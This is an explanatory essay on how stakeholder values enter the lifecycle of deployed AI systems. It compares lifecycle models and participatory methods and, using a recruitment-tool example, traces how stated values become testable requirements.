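# Where stakeholder values enter the lifecycle of a deployed AI system

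## What a lifecycle model is and what counts as a stakeholder value

A lifecycle model of an AI system describes the stages the system passes through, from the first plan to retirement. Engineers use such models to organise their work, and regulators and standards bodies use them to settle who is responsible for what at each stage. The models can also help determine when the people affected by a system could still have changed what it does, though this is harder to establish.

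For example, an employer might receive four hundred applications for one job, use software to score them, and have a recruiter read the top thirty. Somebody decided what a high score should reflect. It may have been a data scientist who, two years earlier, chose "stayed at least three years" as the outcome to predict because the records were available. It may have been the managers whose past hiring decisions became the training data, none of whom knew they were affecting future applicants. The employer also shaped the result by limiting the recruiter's reading to thirty applications. By the time an applicant is rejected, most of these decisions are old, and some were made by companies the applicant has never heard of.

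The *provider* is the company that develops and sells the tool. The *deployer* is the employer, which uses the tool in its own work. If the provider built the tool on a third company's general language model, that model is the *base model*. Its developer also made choices, probably before anyone had proposed using the model for recruitment. An *entry point* is a decision that stakeholders' values can still change. The choice of outcome to predict is an entry point until the provider trains the model on it; after that, changing the outcome means redoing much of the work.

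### Who has a stake, and in what

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), agreed by the member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines stakeholders very broadly as all organisations and individuals involved in an AI system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. It uses the term "AI actors" for stakeholders who play an active part in the lifecycle. The provider's engineers and the employer are AI actors, but the applicant is only a stakeholder.

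The term "stakeholder" comes from management theory. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces it to Freeman, who introduced it in 1984 as a way of thinking about corporate strategy, and gives two definitions. On the wide definition, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect or be affected by an organisation's purpose. On the narrow one, it is anyone without whose support the organisation would not exist. A rejected job applicant is a stakeholder only on the wide definition, since a recruitment tool can sell without the support of the people it rejects.

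It helps to distinguish direct users from affected non-users. The recruiter uses the ranking tool, while the applicant fills in a form and never sees the ranking. Value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account when designing technology, calls people like the applicant indirect stakeholders, because a system can affect them without their interacting with it. Ajmani and colleagues instead call stakeholders primary if the effect on them is clear and direct. Parents assessed by a child-welfare algorithm are therefore primary stakeholders, although social workers operate the software. Secondary stakeholders influence AI systems but have only an unclear relationship with any one of them, like the Reddit moderators who closed thousands of forums to protest the company's data deals with AI firms. Under these definitions, the applicant is a primary stakeholder despite not using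 the tool, while someone whose ten-year-old CV is in the training data is secondary. Teams that consult "users and primary stakeholders" may therefore mean quite different people by that phrase.

The number of potential stakeholders is also a problem. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system faces the public, and for the developer of a base model, nearly everyone does. That may be correct in principle, but it doesn't help a project team decide whom to consult first.

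*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines values as basic beliefs that guide and motivate attitudes or actions. A stakeholder value is something a stakeholder considers important, such as privacy or equal treatment. This definition is descriptive, and people can consider things important that are not worth much. For example, a hiring manager may sincerely value a degree from their own university. That preference can enter a ranking tool as easily as equal treatment can, and finding where it entered does not settle whether it should have been included.

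"Equal treatment" is too general a value to test a tool against. A *requirement* is a specific, checkable statement of what the system or its operators must do. For example, the provider must compare shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women before each release, and hold the release back if the rates differ by more than two percentage points. Designers sometimes lay out the intermediate steps between a value and a requirement as a values hierarchy. People who agree on a value often disagree about the numerical threshold.

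### Three models and what they were for

The current text of the OECD Recommendation has seven phases. For the recruitment tool they would run roughly like this:

1. *Plan and design.* The provider settles what the tool is for and what counts as a good applicant.
2. *Collect and process data.* Engineers gather old applications and hiring records, and throw some of them out.
3. *Build a model, or adapt an existing one.* They train a ranking model from scratch or fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on recruitment data.
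4. *Test, evaluate, verify and validate.* They check the scores against whatever requirements exist by then.
5. *Deploy.* The employer connects the tool to its application system and chooses a cut-off.
6. *Operate and monitor.* Recruiters work from the rankings and somebody, ideally, keeps an eye on the results.
7. *Retire.* The employer switches the tool off and has to do something with the stored scores.

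The phases often repeat, and the OECD does not require them to come in this order. Earlier wording, which JD Supra's *AI Watch* reproduces, had four phases, the first of which combined planning, data and model building. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) recommended a flat list as clearer and "substantively the same", noting that the US standards institute NIST already used one. The change is a little more substantive than that, because the adopted text names the adaptation of existing models, where the old one had only "model building", and makes retirement a separate phase. The list now explicitly covers the work of a provider that starts from someone else's base model, which previously had to be read into "model building".

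The OECD wrote its Recommendation for governments and calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By the end of 2023, 46 countries had signed up to it, so its terms had to fit many legal systems and every kind of AI. The lifecycle phases are therefore broad and come with no working instructions, but they serve well as a common vocabulary. Researchers at MIT, for example, had a language model sort AI governance documents by OECD lifecycle stage, and found that mentions of risk cluster around deployment and operation, with fewer at data collection. That is rather late for a tool trained on old hiring records, because it picks up the preferences in those records before it is deployed.

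The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had project teams in mind. Its authors explain in the Alan Turing Institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* that earlier frameworks had many merits, but that nobody had designed them with ethical governance in view. Their model has three overlapping stages with four activities in each:

- *Design*: project planning, problem formulation, data extraction or procurement, and data analysis.
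- *Development*: preprocessing, model training, testing, and reporting.
- *Deployment*: implementation, user training, use and monitoring, and updating or withdrawal.

The lifecycle here is that of a project, which begins before any system exists. Planning includes deciding whether an algorithm is the right approach, and Leslie and colleagues point out that whoever controls the resources usually makes that decision. This lifecycle also differs from the OECD's by including data gathering in design and making user training a separate activity. In the recruitment case, that means teaching recruiters to explain a ranking to an applicant in plain language and to judge for themselves whether the ranking is good. In the OECD's list, this training has to fit somewhere between deployment and operation.

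The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 5338 in 2023, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). It extends two older standards, one for software and one for systems in general, so that organisations already following those can build on them for AI. Its basic unit is the process, a set of activities with a purpose and an outcome, which may recur in several stages. Some processes are unchanged from the older standards, others have added notes specific to AI, and three are new: acquiring knowledge to put into a model, engineering the data, and continuously validating the system once it is running. To claim conformity, an organisation must carry out every process in the standard or document why a given one is irrelevant.

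The standard's lifecycle processes begin with acquisition and supply, so the lifecycle includes the contract between provider and employer, and separate organisations may own separate stages. The standard also has a separate process for defining stakeholder needs, which comes before the one for system requirements. The team decides whether to build an AI system or a conventional one in the first stage, inception, where it is supposed to weigh those needs alongside risks and business interests.

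### Loops, and models that admit to being wrong

Most lifecycle models arrange the phases in a loop rather than a line. *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* shows them as a wheel, and the Turing model is a circle. The wheel comes from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices.

Part of the reason is trial and error. When a model fails a test, the engineers go back for better data, and ISO/IEC 5338 explicitly allows work to run against the direction of the arrows in its diagram. The other reason, which has more to do with values, is that a deployed system has to handle people and situations nobody planned for, and the world changes after the model is trained, a problem known as drift. For example, applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, so the incoming data no longer resemble the training data, or the employer's work may change,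 so it needs a different kind of applicant. In *AI system lifecycle*, the Australian government accordingly expects that feedback after deployment may change the requirements themselves, not just the model.

The Alan Turing Institute's *What is the Project Lifecycle?* also gives a moral reason for drawing the lifecycle as a circle. It says that withdrawing one system often means starting a project to replace it, and that a team should take responsibility for what happens after the system goes live. This is a fair point, but an arrow from monitoring back to planning only shows that a return is possible. Somebody still needs the authority and budget to make it, which the rejected applicant lacks.

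The same paper calls its model a heuristic, an aid to thinking that makes no claim to be exact, and quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, but some are useful. Projects vary too much for one diagram to fit them all. A small organisation governs its work quite differently from a multinational with teams in several countries, and two projects by the same team may not follow the same course. The model is meant to structure discussion. A team can go through the activities beforehand and ask which ones have ethical weight, then record its decisions against them as the work proceeds. The OECD similarly describes what a lifecycle "typically" involves, and ISO/IEC 5338 prescribes no particular lifecycle, offering its diagram as an example. So a stage that is missing from a model may still exist in practice, with people making decisions in it.

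### The missing stages at ING

A study at the Dutch bank ING found several such stages. In *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 employees, including data scientists, IT engineers and two advisers on model risk, and asked each to go through a recent machine-learning project stage by stage. They compared the answers with three models that engineers used at the time. CRISP-DM, a data-mining process about twenty years old, was still the de facto standard. The other two came from Microsoft. They were the Team Data Science Process and a nine-stage workflow that researchers had based on the practice of the company's own software teams.

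| Stage at ING | CRISP-DM | Team Data Science Process | Microsoft workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Inside other stages | Present | Present |
| Feasibility study | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Documentation | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Model risk assessment | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Monitoring after deployment | Missing | Missing | Present |

The three stages missing from all the models are roughly the ones where someone at the bank could object. The feasibility study ended in a go or no-go decision, based partly on whether the project complied with ethics and governance rules. In the risk assessment, a separate team checked the model against regulations, ethics and the bank's own values. That team worked from the documentation, which one interviewee said took up 70% of people's time. An engineer who planned a project from CRISP-DM alone would not have set aside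 time for these stages.

Haakman and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. It covers one heavily regulated bank, ING, and they had no evidence on whether other organisations treat documentation the same way. All the interviewees worked for ING, and the outsiders who tried out models in live demonstrations were business managers, so the findings concern what practitioners needed and provide little information about customers. The researchers also didn't come across any system at the end of its life, which they attributed to machine learning being so new in finance.

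The ING paper is now best read as history. The Turing model and ISO/IEC 5338 both include monitoring and withdrawing a system, and the Turing model makes reporting a separate stage. The OECD had already included monitoring in 2019, a year before the ING paper, which suggests that policy people and engineers were not reading each other's lifecycle models.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

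Even with a complete set of stages, the values a team started with may not be the ones applicants get. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes this gap by distinguishing three kinds of values. *Intended* values are those the designers aim for. *Embodied* values are intended values that the system, because of how it was designed, respects or furthers when people use it properly. *Realised* values are those that actual use brings about.

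Suppose the designers of the recruitment tool intend it to treat men and women equally and to give each applicant individual attention. For equal treatment, they remove names and gender from the applications. The model still learns to reward unbroken careers, which counts against women who took parental leave, so equal treatment is intended but not embodied. For individual attention, they build a screen that shows the recruiter the reasons behind each score. The screen works in trials, where recruiters read it, so individual attention is both intended and embodied. Then the employer, short of staff, rejects everyone below a certain score without opening the screen. Its use of the tool realises speed, which nobody had listed as a value, but neither equal treatment nor individual attention.

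Each gap needs a different repair, often by a different organisation. The employer can restore individual attention by changing how its recruiters work, without changing the software. Equal treatment needs a new design, so the provider has to make it. In a third case, the harm comes from something nobody had considered, such as the tool marking down people returning to work after a long illness. The designers then have to add the missing value to their list of intended values before they can redesign the tool.

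Van de Poel focuses on embodied values because intended and realised values are poor evidence about the system itself. People with good intentions can still produce a bad design. Realised values become known only once a system is running, and they may result more from misuse or bad luck than from the design. For example, one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe by design. An assessor can look for embodied values before release.

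Harms that are systematic but unintended are difficult cases for this account. If a recommender system keeps pushing its users into echo chambers but nobody designed it to, it does not embody that disvalue. This seems too lenient. Van de Poel replies that if the definition dropped intention, a bread knife would embody killing. He argues that once a harm recurs, the designers acquire a duty to design against it, and a system that still produces the harm fails to embody the corresponding positive value. This is a reasonable answer, but van de Poel says only that the duty begins "at some point". For the women whom the ranking tool marks down, a great deal depends on when it begins and on whether anyone is monitoring the tool closely enough to notice that it has.

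Other scholars object to the whole idea of embedding values in a machine because it treats values as fixed, when people's values also change as they live with a technology. Recruiters who have worked with scores for a year may come to think of a high score as what merit means. The objection has force, though it seems to be a reason to ask people again later more than a reason to give up the distinction. Unlike a bread knife, an AI system can also change after it is built. If it keeps learning, or its provider keeps updating it, it can lose a value its designers had successfully embodied in it, even though nobody decided to give that value up.

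## How lifecycle models locate the points where values can enter

A stage of the lifecycle contains many decisions, and stakeholders care about only some of them. While building the recruitment tool's model, the provider chooses an outcome to predict, a type of model, an error measure and a batch size (how many applications the model processes between updates). Applicants have good reason to care which outcome the provider chooses but little reason to care about the batch size. To find entry points, somebody has to pick out the decisions that matter to stakeholders.

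Researchers and practitioners have proposed several ways to map the points where values can enter. Their maps look rather different, partly because they started from different material: a textbook workflow, a series of workshops, the meetings of one IT department, the technical parts of an AI system, and a list of people to interview.

### Eight decisions that pass two tests

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit procedure in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They work in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They took a generic machine-learning workflow, loosely based on a textbook and on the Microsoft workflow that the ING researchers had used for comparison. For each decision in it, they asked whether stakeholders have preferences about the decision and whether putting it under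 collective control could give effect to those preferences. They use "stakeholders" broadly, often including the general public.

For the recruitment tool, the eight decision points they arrive at would look roughly like this:

1. *Authorising the use case.* Should an AI system score applicants at all? The best solution may involve no technology.
2. *Collecting and curating data.* Which old applications and hiring records should the provider use, and which are too biased to keep?
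3. *Labelling.* Who marks past applicants as good or bad hires, and what happens when the markers disagree?
4. *Choosing a model architecture.* The type of model affects how well anyone can explain a score and how much energy the tool uses.
5. *Setting training objectives and metrics.* What should the tool learn to reward, and how much accuracy is it worth giving up for fairness?
6. *Fine-tuning and alignment.* If the provider starts from a base model, which principles should further training instil?
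7. *Evaluating the system and deciding whether to deploy it.* Has the finished tool met the agreed thresholds?
8. *Adjusting behaviour at runtime.* Which outside sources may the running tool consult, and which principles limit what it produces?

It is usually easy to establish that stakeholders care about a decision, but harder to act on their preferences. In the choice of architecture, for example, few applicants have a view on neural networks, and Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical constraints to dismiss public opinion. They propose asking people about the consequences instead, such as how explainable a score should be. Developers can then rule out architectures whose consequences people find unacceptable, without putting the final choice to a vote. This is sensible, but it makes the test very easy to pass, because almost every engineering decision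 has some consequence that somebody cares about. They count every stage of their workflow except monitoring and maintenance as a point where values can enter.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, applies a stricter standard. It includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions, so user testing without such influence does not count. Among these projects, participation is most common in problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less common in model development or training. This suggests that some of the eight points where values can enter are seldom used in practice.

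For most of their points, Bachmann and colleagues also set out the available options, the preferences people might hold about them and the form the result would take. This is useful because people cannot be consulted about options that nobody can state. It also shows that some decisions have to be made earlier than one might expect. One of their examples is software that filters job applications. Stakeholders might accept it only if it shows little bias, which no developer can promise before building it. But stakeholders can decide at the start which measures of bias count and what results the finished system must achieve. By release, most of the argument is over, and the remaining question is whether the system has achieved those results. If the provider first invites an applicants' group at that point, the measures will already have been chosen.

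Deciding who counts as a stakeholder, and how much weight each group's preferences carry, comes before the eight listed decisions. The weights may differ from one decision to the next. Bachmann and colleagues think people should set them democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but they leave open how to identify the stakeholders.

### Why monitoring is not on the list

Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring and maintenance outside the scope of their article. They acknowledge the problem of drift and the growing importance of audits, but they see these as mainly matters of large-scale governance, "less amenable" to the kind of collective decision they study.

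Monitoring is mostly observation. For example, whether a tool shortlisted fewer women in March than in February is a factual question that a vote can't settle. Social choice methods also need a set of options to choose from, and problems in a running system tend to arise without one.

But monitoring also involves decisions. Somebody chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap should raise an alarm. When it does, somebody decides whether to retrain the model, return to an earlier version or withdraw the tool. Applicants have preferences about all of this, and the options are at least as easy to list as model architectures, so these decisions seem to pass both tests. The omission is odder still because the list includes adjusting behaviour at runtime, which also happens after deployment. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting the numerical thresholds for release by taking something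 like the median of people's proposals, and the same method could set the gap at which the employer must switch the tool off. They also want to know whether a system disregards the same groups over a long series of decisions, which requires monitoring. Leaving monitoring out is a reasonable way to limit an article, but a project team that used the eight points as a checklist would stop checking too early.

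*Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, makes a practical case for keeping stakeholders involved after launch. It draws on a researcher's work in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. Even highly participatory projects often lose their participants at launch, and control goes back to whoever built or commissioned the system. But new training data, model updates and expansions to new places all require further decisions. In Malawi, the researcher's team is designing a voice-based system for reporting crises in which community councils would oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. The essay describes such projects as early experiments. Travel, translation and payments to participants have already cost more than a typical AI budget allows, and nobody knows yet whether a council can act fast enough in an emergency. The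 Malawi project shows that people can identify decisions to share, but it isn't evidence that shared control works after launch.

### Five phases run jointly

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, include maintenance from the outset. Their complaint about existing projects is that they consult stakeholders briefly and usually in a single phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem, deploying the system and governing it afterwards. Rather than select particular decisions for outside input, they propose that citizens, domain specialists and technologists run every phase together:

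- *Co-framing.* The group agrees on the problem, a first register of risks and a plan for participation. It asks which communities the system will affect and what has gone wrong with similar ones.
- *Co-design.* It chooses data sources, types of model and ideas for the interface, and works out how to use people's feedback when some components are already trained.
- *Co-implementation.* The team gathers data, trains the model and tests it, while citizens review summaries of the data and reports of errors.
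- *Co-deployment.* Citizens' representatives help test the system before it goes live, and a charter says who is responsible for harms that emerge. The group also decides how long the model counts as valid and what would make them withdraw or redesign it.
- *Co-maintenance.* Regular audits compare the system with its original aims. The group settles who pays for them, and how to obtain consent again when the system's functions change.

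Bachmann and colleagues' list lacks questions like these about withdrawal and renewed consent. If the provider changed how the recruitment tool scores career breaks, for example, somebody would have to ask whether earlier agreement to the tool still held. The method's weakness is that it doesn't rank its 21 guiding questions, which cover everything from the choice of base model to the preservation of institutional memory. A project following it therefore has little indication of which questions most deserve citizens' time.

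The proposal rests on a literature review and four three-hour workshops held in Montréal between January and May 2024. The twenty participants were nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates, and between five and nine people attended each workshop. Mushkani and colleagues drew four themes from the transcripts. Participants wanted decision-making power to move towards the people affected, repeated exchanges of knowledge instead of one consultation, privacy measures that suit local norms, and a proper budget. One participant said that monthly meetings could continue only if the project paid for community members' childcare and travel.

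Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that no lay citizens attended the workshops, which is a weakness in a proposal to put lay citizens in charge. The workshops show that a small group of well-informed people in one city found the idea convincing, but not whether it reduces harm or what it costs, because nobody has yet run a project this way. The paper describes community feedback on error logs leading a team to collect more data, but it doesn't identify the project, and its limitations section calls the lifecycle a conceptual framework.

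The call for shared power also led Mushkani and colleagues to include community veto rights throughout the lifecycle. A veto is stronger than anything else in these maps because it lets people stop a decision, not just comment on it. It is also the part they explain least. They do not say who holds the veto, how the holders reach a decision, or whether it stops a whole project or only one phase. In their account of co-maintenance, citizen assemblies "may recommend" changing, suspending or retiring a system, which is much weaker than a veto. They also admit that they have not examined how a veto would fit with an organisation's own accountability. For example, if applicants' representatives blocked an update that the employer needed to comply with discrimination law, the employer would still be legally responsible.

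### Entry points in an office

Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021), in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, looked for the points where values can enter software development in a working organisation. They spent a year working with the IT unit of a large public body, which had about 500 staff and used the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe). Agile teams build software in short cycles and revise the plan after each one, and SAFe coordinates many such teams. The researchers read project documents, attended about 45 hours of large planning meetings, and asked 16 interviewees directly where in SAFe human values could come in. They then sorted the answers into themes. They had expected software tools to be a theme but dropped it for lack of evidence, and they added organisational culture because people kept bringing it up.

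Many of the suggestions concerned artefacts, the documents that teams work from. Eleven interviewees named the user story, a short statement of what a user wants to do and why. A value fits naturally in the "why". For the recruitment tool, a story might say that a recruiter wants to see the reasons behind each score so that every applicant gets individual attention. A manager at the IT unit favoured user stories because they are the work that actually gets done.

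Other suggestions concerned roles. The product owner, who decides what a team builds next, could keep values in view, and a new "values translator" could explain them to engineers, though one developer called people with the necessary mix of skills "unicorns". Teams could also discuss values at their regular meetings, which SAFe calls ceremonies. Interviewees liked this idea for project launches and reviews but disagreed about the daily stand-up, where the same developer expected people to ignore the discussion. They also suggested extending existing user testing to check whether the software met people's expectations about values. Suggestions about culture covered hiring, the example set by leaders and shared responsibility.

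These entry points are more concrete than a box marked "plan and design". A planning meeting, for example, has a date and an agenda that someone can add to. But they are all places for staff to raise values. Hussain and colleagues interviewed nobody outside the organisation. User stories can also leave out people the system affects, because they describe what a user wants, and a job applicant never uses the ranking tool. The study also covered software in general, so it offers little help with decisions specific to AI, such as how to label data or respond to drift.

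The organisation was also atypical. The researchers chose it partly because it had written down its values, and they acknowledge that this may have led interviewees to exaggerate the importance of those values. Even so, the teams they observed talked mostly about functions, deadlines and who was waiting for whom. The teams occasionally mentioned accessibility and reliability but did not explicitly discuss values.

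### Technical layers instead of stages

Some decisions that affect an AI system do not belong to any one project. Metagov's *Collective Governance for AI*, a community-written guide, therefore divides AI by technical layer instead of by time. The layers cover model design, training and tuning, the data behind the models, the information a running system can draw on, the computers it runs on and the interface people see. Public policy and culture have their own sections. For each layer, the contributors pose a question or two, such as where the data come from and who gave permission, and list possible strategies with examples of existing projects.

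The reasoning is that communities may find the parts of AI more manageable than the whole, which looks like a single product that only an enormous company could control. An employer cannot change how a developer trained a base model, but it may be able to run an open model on its own computers and keep applicants' data there. People who supply data can form a cooperative and negotiate the terms together. Workers can bargain over how employers use AI, as they did in the 2023 Hollywood strike. A project plan can easily omit these opportunities, because a union agreement or data cooperative may exist before the project starts and outlast it.

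The drawback is that the layers don't show when each decision can be made. A developer can make decisions about training data before training, but those decisions are almost entirely closed to an employer who buys the finished tool. The boundaries between layers are also somewhat arbitrary. In one revision, the editors moved community involvement in labelling from the training layer to the data layer. Metagov addresses timing only when it discusses feedback loops, suggesting that collective power over deployment could put pressure on developers to train models differently. Employers' refusals to buy one version of a tool could then plausibly affect the design of the next, but the guide gives no example of this.

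*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) also uses layers. The foundation layer is the base model. Above it is a "subfloor" for a particular field, which might hold fine-tuned models, curated datasets, audits and ways to seek redress. The surface layer is a specific use. The paper's reason for concentrating on the upper two layers is that participation becomes manageable when people can draw on what they know. A patient may have little to say about a general language model but can insist that a medical one not repeat known biases in judging pain. By the same logic, job seekers' organisations could help set shared rules for recruitment models, and each employer's applicants could then have a say in whether that employer uses one.

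### Who was responsible at each stage

Lifecycle models can help identify overlooked groups of people as well as overlooked decisions. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and sorted them by the stage they addressed and the group they were for. Most were for designers and developers, and dealt with data, modelling or testing. Comparatively few were for leaders, end-users or affected communities, or for the earliest stages, when an organisation decides whether the system is worth building and what problem it should solve. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective.

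Much of the same team then turned this grid into a method of assessment in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). They propose that outside experts examine both how an organisation built a system and how well it turned out, ideally after every stage. A matrix lists six groups (leaders, designers, developers, the staff who pilot and integrate the system, end-users and affected communities) against the stages from the initial case for the system to monitoring. Each cell should show how much responsibility that group had at that stage. They leave the cells blank because the answers vary from system to system.

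The assessor interviews people about what someone in their role should have considered at a given stage, what they actually did, and who should have owned the decision. The assessor also asks some of them which stakeholders they talked to and how they used what they heard, then grades the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team that never asked how people currently do the job, or how the system would fit in, gets the lowest grade on that item. In the recruitment case, the assessor could find that nobody represented applicants when the provider chose the outcome to predict, even if the provider had documented the choice perfectly.

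Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted its intended users at the start. It was poorly received in testing and never went into use. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users, one of whom had wanted concrete information about the model's effects but found no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and some interviewees struggled to recall or explain early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment may gain most from having it early.

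Neither trial included anyone from an affected community. The matrix has a row for these communities, but the interview guide has only general questions for them, about how the model might affect them and how they can give their views, because they may know less about the model. The method therefore collects the least information from them, although they have the most at stake. One of the housing agency's end-users doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions, which is a reason to write better ones.

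The stages also fit real projects imperfectly, since projects blended or revisited them, and several interviewees had filled more than one role. Kim and colleagues consulted six outside experts, some of whom wanted changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as adding a role for "integrators" or skipping stages. An employer that buys a recruitment tool, for example, cannot say much about how the provider labelled its data.

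### The maps side by side

| Map | What it divides AI into | How its makers find entry points | Coverage after release | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Eight decisions | Ask whether stakeholders have preferences that could take effect | Runtime behaviour, but not monitoring | Conceptual argument |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Five jointly run phases | Give citizens and experts questions to answer together | Audits, updates, withdrawal | Literature review and four workshops with 20 people |
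| Hussain and colleagues | Artefacts, roles, ceremonies, practices, culture | Ask staff where values would fit into their work | Little beyond review meetings | 16 interviews and observation in one organisation |
| Metagov | Technical layers | Collect strategies and existing projects for each layer | Hosting, interfaces and sources of information, without timing | Examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Stakeholder groups at each stage | Interview people about their part in each stage | Deployment and monitoring, but not retirement | Two trials and six expert interviews |

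These approaches differ in how likely they are to reveal, for example, the employer's decision to reject everyone below a certain score without looking at the screen that explains it. The eight decision points mostly concern the model and its output, so a team could work through them all and never discuss the cut-off. User stories would not help much, because the employer sets the cut-off after the provider's software teams have finished. Mushkani and colleagues' approach might catch it during co-deployment, if someone raised it. Kim and colleagues' interview guide is the most likely to reveal it, because interviewers ask end-users directly how they use the model's output to make a decision. But these interviews would reveal it only once recruiters were using the tool, by which time the cut-off might already have kept people out of jobs.

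### Adapt the process or rebuild it

Hussain and colleagues call for "evolution rather than revolution" in how organisations make software. The best argument for this is that busy teams work from the documents and meetings they already have. Their interviewees thought changes would succeed only in places and forms practitioners already knew. A value in a user story gets attention because somebody has to finish the story, whereas a separate ethics document is easy to leave unread. The IT unit's privacy officer had already set a precedent by discussing with project teams what data they collected and where they stored them, which didn't require reinventing software development.

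Hussain and colleagues warn, though, that some organisations may be unable to afford the hiring and training that adaptation involves. Of the 24 changes in their summary, 12 modify something that already exists, nine introduce new documents, roles or meetings, and three concern culture. But a team can start with the user stories and assess the results.

Mushkani and colleagues want a "fundamental re-architecture" of how organisations produce AI. Their phases follow much the same order as an ordinary lifecycle, so the main change would be who makes the decisions. The best argument for that change is that adapting the existing process leaves decisions with the same people. Under Hussain and colleagues' proposals, a product owner would look after values while working within a framework that, at the time of the study, put economics first among its principles. When protecting a value costs money,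 the product owner has a reason to postpone it, and the people it would have protected are not at the meeting to object. The IT unit's staff could explain how to write values into user stories but were not doing it, so a lack of ideas was evidently not the main obstacle. User stories also come too late to settle whether a system should exist. Better ones would not have fixed the problem with the document-tagging tool, which one of its designers said "no one was asking for".

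Nobody has tested either proposal, so the evidence doesn't show which is better. The choice depends largely on whether the staff and the people affected want the same thing. If they do, and what they want keeps getting lost between the plan and the finished software, Hussain and colleagues' changes are the obvious place to start. But an employer and a rejected applicant may want different things from a cut-off score, and a user story can't reconcile them. In that case, Mushkani and colleagues are right that someone outside the organisation needs the power to refuse.

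A provider could limit that power to some phases. It could give applicants' representatives a binding vote at a go/no-go meeting like ING's, and another before release, while leaving the batch size to its engineers. It would still have to decide who the representatives are, what happens when they vote no, and who pays for their childcare.

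## Turning a stated value into a testable requirement

Applicants' representatives who vote on a tool before its release need a requirement they can check, since any provider can say that its tool treats everyone equally. Many methods for turning a value into a requirement come from value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington around 1990.

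### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In a *conceptual* investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and works out what those values mean in the setting. In an *empirical* investigation, it uses interviews, surveys or prototype trials to find out what stakeholders need and think. In a *technical* investigation, it examines which features support or obstruct the values, and builds and tests alternatives. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, stress that these investigations can overlap and come in any order, since the results of each should inform the others.

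For the recruitment tool, conceptual work might show that equal treatment can mean either judging everyone by the same criteria or giving each group a similar chance. Interviews might then show that applicants returning from parental leave worry more about the gap in their CVs than about their names. Engineers could test how much the score depends on unbroken employment, and the team might then go back and ask which meaning it had been using.

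The order matters little, as a project to install solar technology at a heritage site at Aalto University in Finland shows. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes how the researchers first predicted, from conceptual work, that preserving the site and modernising its energy supply might conflict irresolvably. They then tested prototypes and found a potentially acceptable compromise, a design with "subtle visibility".

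A team can take values from a list or ask stakeholders for them. Friedman and colleagues listed thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. Critics prefer to ask stakeholders, because a list can steer a team towards the values on it. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe two groups of students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list that included privacy and named privacy as the main ethical issue. The other group talked to customers at the shop instead and named helpfulness. They learned that privacy came second for customers who got prompt service in return for their location data. Because only one group read the list and only the other visited the shop, the exercise can't show whether the list or the visit caused the different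 answers.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, recommend both using a list of values and consulting stakeholders. A list can omit values that matter in a particular place, but stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, or the team may not have invited the right people.

After people have spoken, someone still has to decide which value they were expressing. In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) started from descriptions of how users of technology for older people should feel, such as "informed" or "empowered". Five analysts separately matched these feelings to a psychologist's standard list of values and then negotiated their differences, so the result was the analysts' agreement about what other people value. They needed context to match the feelings to values,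 because an older person and a relative who cares for them want to be informed about different things.

### From value to norm to requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy has a value at the top, *norms* below it, and design requirements below each norm. Norms are the properties or capabilities a design should have to support the value. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which van de Poel used the example of housing for hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, which becomes a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

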